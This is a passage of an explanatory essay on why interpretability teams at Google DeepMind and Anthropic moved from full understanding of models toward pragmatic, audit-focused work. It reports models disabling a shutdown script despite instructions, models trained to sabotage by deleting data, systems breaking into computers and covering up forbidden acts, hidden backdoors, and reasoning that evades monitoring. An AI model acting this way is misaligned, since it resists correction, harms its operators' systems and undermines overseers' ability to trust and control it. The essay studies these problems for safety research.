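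These tools are better at finding signs of a problem than at ruling one out. If the Jacobian lens shows "trick", an auditor has a reason to investigate, even if the word turns out to be harmless. If the word doesn't appear, the concept may still be present but need more than one token, sit at another layer, or have a form that the model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a hidden backdoor as a possible example of the last case, since a model may be unable to describe its own trigger. A linear probe might detect the trigger, but only if someone already suspected it.

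In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does "not believe" that the model has coherent dangerous goals, a judgement based on many kinds of evidence.

Researchers can't judge how much reassurance a clean audit gives without knowing how often audits miss real problems. Anthropic has begun to study this in another blind auditing game, with three models it trained to sabotage the company's work by deleting data or breaking code. The models misbehave mostly when Anthropic's own staff use them, so an auditor has to look in the right setting. But Anthropic did not train them to hide their sabotage or evade an audit, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well audits work on a model that tries to do either.

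## Why did leading teams stop making full understanding their main aim?

In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's team scaled back its research on sparse autoencoders, Dario Amodei gave a timeline for what Anthropic hoped to achieve in interpretability. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at both companies had adopted more limited aims.

### An MRI for AI

Amodei wanted a checkup that would very probably find a wide range of faults in a new model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan the model, correct it with further training and scan it again, much as doctors use an MRI to follow a treatment. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Recent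 results from the work on circuits and the auditing game had encouraged Amodei.

This kind of scan does not require full understanding. A doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces speech, and a company could stop trying to explain a whole model and still pursue Amodei's goal. But his confidence came largely from progress in finding features and circuits, which researchers had pursued as steps towards a full explanation.

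Amodei also thought there might not be enough time, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He called deploying such AI in total ignorance of how it works "basically unacceptable". If it arrived that early, the reliable scan would come three to nine years after the AI it was most needed for. He proposed limiting chip exports to China, which might give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, and spending part of that lead on interpretability. Even the whole lead would be shorter than the smallest of these gaps. But Amodei thought every advance in interpretability would still help, by making it a little easier to diagnose a model's problems. The researchers who later gave up on full understanding valued partial results for much the same reason.

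### DeepMind's pivot

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had once listed 19 ways in which interpretability might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. During 2025 he was saying that the attempt at full understanding had not succeeded. On 1 December he and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year they had moved from ambitious interpretability, which aims at full or nearly full understanding of a network, to pragmatic interpretability, which uses partial understanding to solve a specific, measurable problem.

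In their scheme, a researcher begins with a "North Star", a goal that would directly help AGI's arrival go well, such as finding out whether a model is secretly working against its developers. Nobody can study this goal directly, because the models that matter most do not exist yet. The researcher therefore picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models, where success would convince the researcher that the goal had come closer. The auditing game qualifies, but reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error does not, because nobody knows what a given reduction would make possible.

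Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the model. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a test in which a model solves mathematics problems on a computer that is due to shut it down before it has finished. The model can disable the shutdown script, and some models do so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that its apparent instinct for self-preservation was confusion, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took precedence, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without using any interpretability tools.

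They said that such work no longer counted as mechanistic interpretability, that they were proposing something broader, and that the team's name mattered less than whether the team applied its skills to the most useful problems.

A proxy task can mislead too. The team imagined a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly states that it is about to lie. The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark of such statements but miss real deception. The team recommended that researchers keep looking for ways their own proxies fail. One reviewer objected that they had not explained who should do this or when, so a task could drift from its purpose unnoticed. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the measures that the team had just abandoned.

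### What DeepMind regretted

Nanda and colleagues saw "genuine partial progress" in the field, but thought its useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. Near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach" to them. They could not rule out that it would work with more time and investment, and they did not want everyone to stop trying. Their advice was about where the next researcher should work, and they thought too many people already preferred the more beautiful problems.

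They were harder on their own record, and now thought they had made "significant tactical errors" in their work on sparse autoencoders. They had spent much of 2024 on these, hoping to turn any activation into something a person could read. They had judged each new design by its reconstruction scores, though perfect reconstruction, which would have been wonderful, seemed highly unrealistic. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they learned little about whether their original hope was right.

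They learned more from the practical tests of March 2025, because they had made a prediction that could fail, and it mostly did. They doubt that better reconstruction scores would ever have let them judge with any confidence how useful the method was.

Better management would probably not have saved the ambitious programme. The poor results came from sparse autoencoders themselves, not from how the team measured them, so better measurements would probably have led the team to drop the method sooner. The mistake they admitted delayed them by perhaps a year, but there is little reason to think it kept them from fully explaining a language model.

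### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's main focus had historically been "a long-term research agenda aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. It had planned to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to affect safety work "either immediately or in the medium term (6 to 18 months)". It had also begun to study how models think at levels of abstraction other than features and circuits.

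Lindsey attributed the shift to changes in the models and in the demands on his team. "Interpretability is needed for present-day safety work", he wrote, because developers have to understand misbehaviour, catch it as it happens and anticipate how training will shape a model's aims. He worried that the company could become "less able to catch problems" by reading what models write, since models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

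The other pressure came from incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Lindsey saw "a growing need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis, and legible public communication". These investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted, so they are natural work for his team. Anthropic's website now describes the group as increasingly applying its methods to real models.

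Lindsey's points explain why the team is in a hurry, but someone could accept all of them and still expect the old agenda of full understanding to succeed in twenty years. The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

The two teams' approaches differ somewhat. Nanda and colleagues want a measurable task to guide a project from early on. By their account, Lindsey prefers to follow his curiosity about a strange behaviour, trying whatever tools are available until he understands it, and uses a measurable task mainly to confirm the result at the end. They cite his work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as a model of pragmatic research. They think his team is unusually good at this curiosity-led approach but would not recommend it to most people.

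DeepMind's shutdown experiment also looks less reassuring given Lindsey's worry. It worked because Gemini's written reasoning gave the cause of its confusion. If a model had taken the same strange action without writing out its reasoning, the team would have had to look inside it for an explanation.

### The case for the old aim

Leo Gao, who trained the weight-sparse transformers, thinks people have declared ambitious interpretability dead far too early. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print out a few values. Each printout gives only a small clue, so the programmer can work for a long time under a mistaken assumption. A debugger shows the program's whole state at once, and the programmer often discovers several mistaken assumptions in the first minute. Gao thinks this fuller view matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as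 that a model shares its developers' aims or that it is only pretending to.

He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works, and not just that it has worked so far, has some chance of predicting when it will fail.

Gao argues that progress on ambitious work can be measured. One test is the strict one that Bricken and colleagues proposed, which runs the network on activations predicted from written explanations. Another, causal scrubbing, uses an explanation of a circuit to identify activations that should not matter if the explanation is right, replaces them with activations from other inputs, and checks that the network performs as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Researchers therefore use weaker versions, and few want to publish a more rigorous result that looks worse. Gao takes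 the zeros as a sign of how much room there is to improve and asks the field to reward rigour. Someone at DeepMind could cite the same scores to explain why the goal feels out of reach.

Gao's best evidence of progress is the Alice-and-Bob task. In 2022 researchers explained how an ordinary small model does it, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. At 64 channels per head, that is over 1,500 channels, and the circuit left out the perceptrons. Gao's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models to be readable while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. He hopes next for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that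 full understanding may be impossible.

A reader of Gao's essay asked what full understanding would consist of. Nobody could keep everything about a large model in mind, since the model has absorbed so much detail about the world. Even if a person only had to answer any particular question about the model, given plenty of time, being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires knowing the whole network. A person could still give an answer with good evidence but no guarantee. The reader thought this was worth having but could not see how it differed from pragmatic interpretability.

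This objection counts against the word "full" more than against Gao's research. His circuits pass a much stronger test than most pragmatic work does, and the reader was happy for such research to continue. The two probably disagree very little about what people should do in the next year.

### Gave up too soon, or started too late

Richard Ngo made a more basic complaint in a comment on DeepMind's announcement. He distrusted choosing research by its expected effect within ten years, because he thought it steers people away from the deepest discoveries, whose uses nobody can foresee. Newton, for example, could not have explained in advance how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked out the theory. Ngo saw the same habit across AI safety, where he thought much of a generation had settled for small improvements instead of aiming for a solution. He considered pragmatic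 interpretability a milder case than most.

Others replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely expect such improvements to reduce the danger a good deal. One pointed out that scientific curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that worried them all. Nanda and colleagues had anticipated part of Ngo's objection. They agreed that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work and that some of the field should keep doing it, but they disagreed about how much. Their own rule is to explore for about two weeks and then decide whether to continue. A researcher with Ngo's outlook would find two weeks far too short, even with the option to continue.

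Dan Hendrycks thought the field had changed course far too late. He thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of open problems in AI safety because he already doubted it. He blamed the delay partly on what he called a culture of genius worship, particularly around Chris Olah.

Hendrycks can fairly claim to have been early, and the approach he preferred, working from a single direction for each concept, has done well in the practical tests of 2025 and in the audit of Sonnet 4.5. But leaving a topic off a list is not a prediction of how it will fail. Many of the people who proposed full understanding had themselves called it a long shot, so its failure does not show that trying it was foolish. Hendrycks's stronger point is that too many researchers made the same gamble for years.

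Some people who believe in interpretability also supported the pragmatic turn. Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who later dismissed Cammarata's essay as a hunch, has publicly answered the field's sceptics. Nanda and colleagues named him among those who had already made their points.

### Wrong, slow or overtaken

The simplest explanation for the change is that the original hopes were mistaken. Several results from sparse autoencoders support this, in particular that some features are curved, so no list of directions captures them exactly, and that different training runs can produce different dictionaries from the same activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that researchers have often asked questions the data cannot settle, because several explanations fit the same computation equally well. If so, more effort with the same methods will not find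 the right explanation, and researchers should treat each one as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

The paper's warning about random networks also applies to linear probes, which the pragmatists use routinely. A probe that catches harmful requests in new prompts is useful whatever signal it relies on, so the pragmatists don't need a correct explanation as long as they test the result. Ambitious interpretability does need one, because its aim is to explain the model. This is a good reason for a practical team to change course, but the warning counts only against particular methods, and weight-sparse models and decomposed weights may avoid some of the problem.

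Slow progress alone doesn't explain the change. DeepMind's team lost time to a poor measure of success, and Gao's plan still has a model from 2018 as its next milestone. But slow progress is a problem only if something is about to overtake the research, and people on every side of this argument think that will happen.

AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, compared the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.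 If the pace held, a five-year interpretability programme would have to keep up with about ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AI can also speed up interpretability, as Goodfire's neuron-labelling agents do, but only where people can reliably check the results.

This acceleration cannot be the whole explanation, because most of DeepMind's shift took place before the speed-up that METR measured. DeepMind had scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders by March 2025 and described its wider change of strategy that December. Its researchers mentioned rapid progress and the possibility that AGI was fairly near, but their own failed predictions came first. Anthropic's shift took place between late 2025 and late 2026, while its models were improving faster, hiding more of their reasoning and breaking into other people's computers. These immediate pressures seem to have mattered more at Anthropic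 than disappointment with the tools.

Partial understanding had also become useful to both teams. In 2021 a researcher who gave up on explaining a whole network had few obvious problems to work on, because language models were not yet capable enough to do much harm and nobody was auditing them before release. By 2025 a rough direction in a model's activations could change the result of a safety audit. Nanda and colleagues wrote that the best argument for their new approach was that it seemed to be having an effect, which they ranked above any judgment of the old approach. By that reasoning, a team could leave ambitious interpretability even if it still thought the work was as likely to succeed as ever.

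How much is lost by no longer making full understanding the main aim depends on how closely future AI resembles today's models, which neither camp can settle yet. Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, so experience with these models will carry over. Gao expects the difference to be large, in which case tools that nobody quite understands could stop working when people depend on them most.
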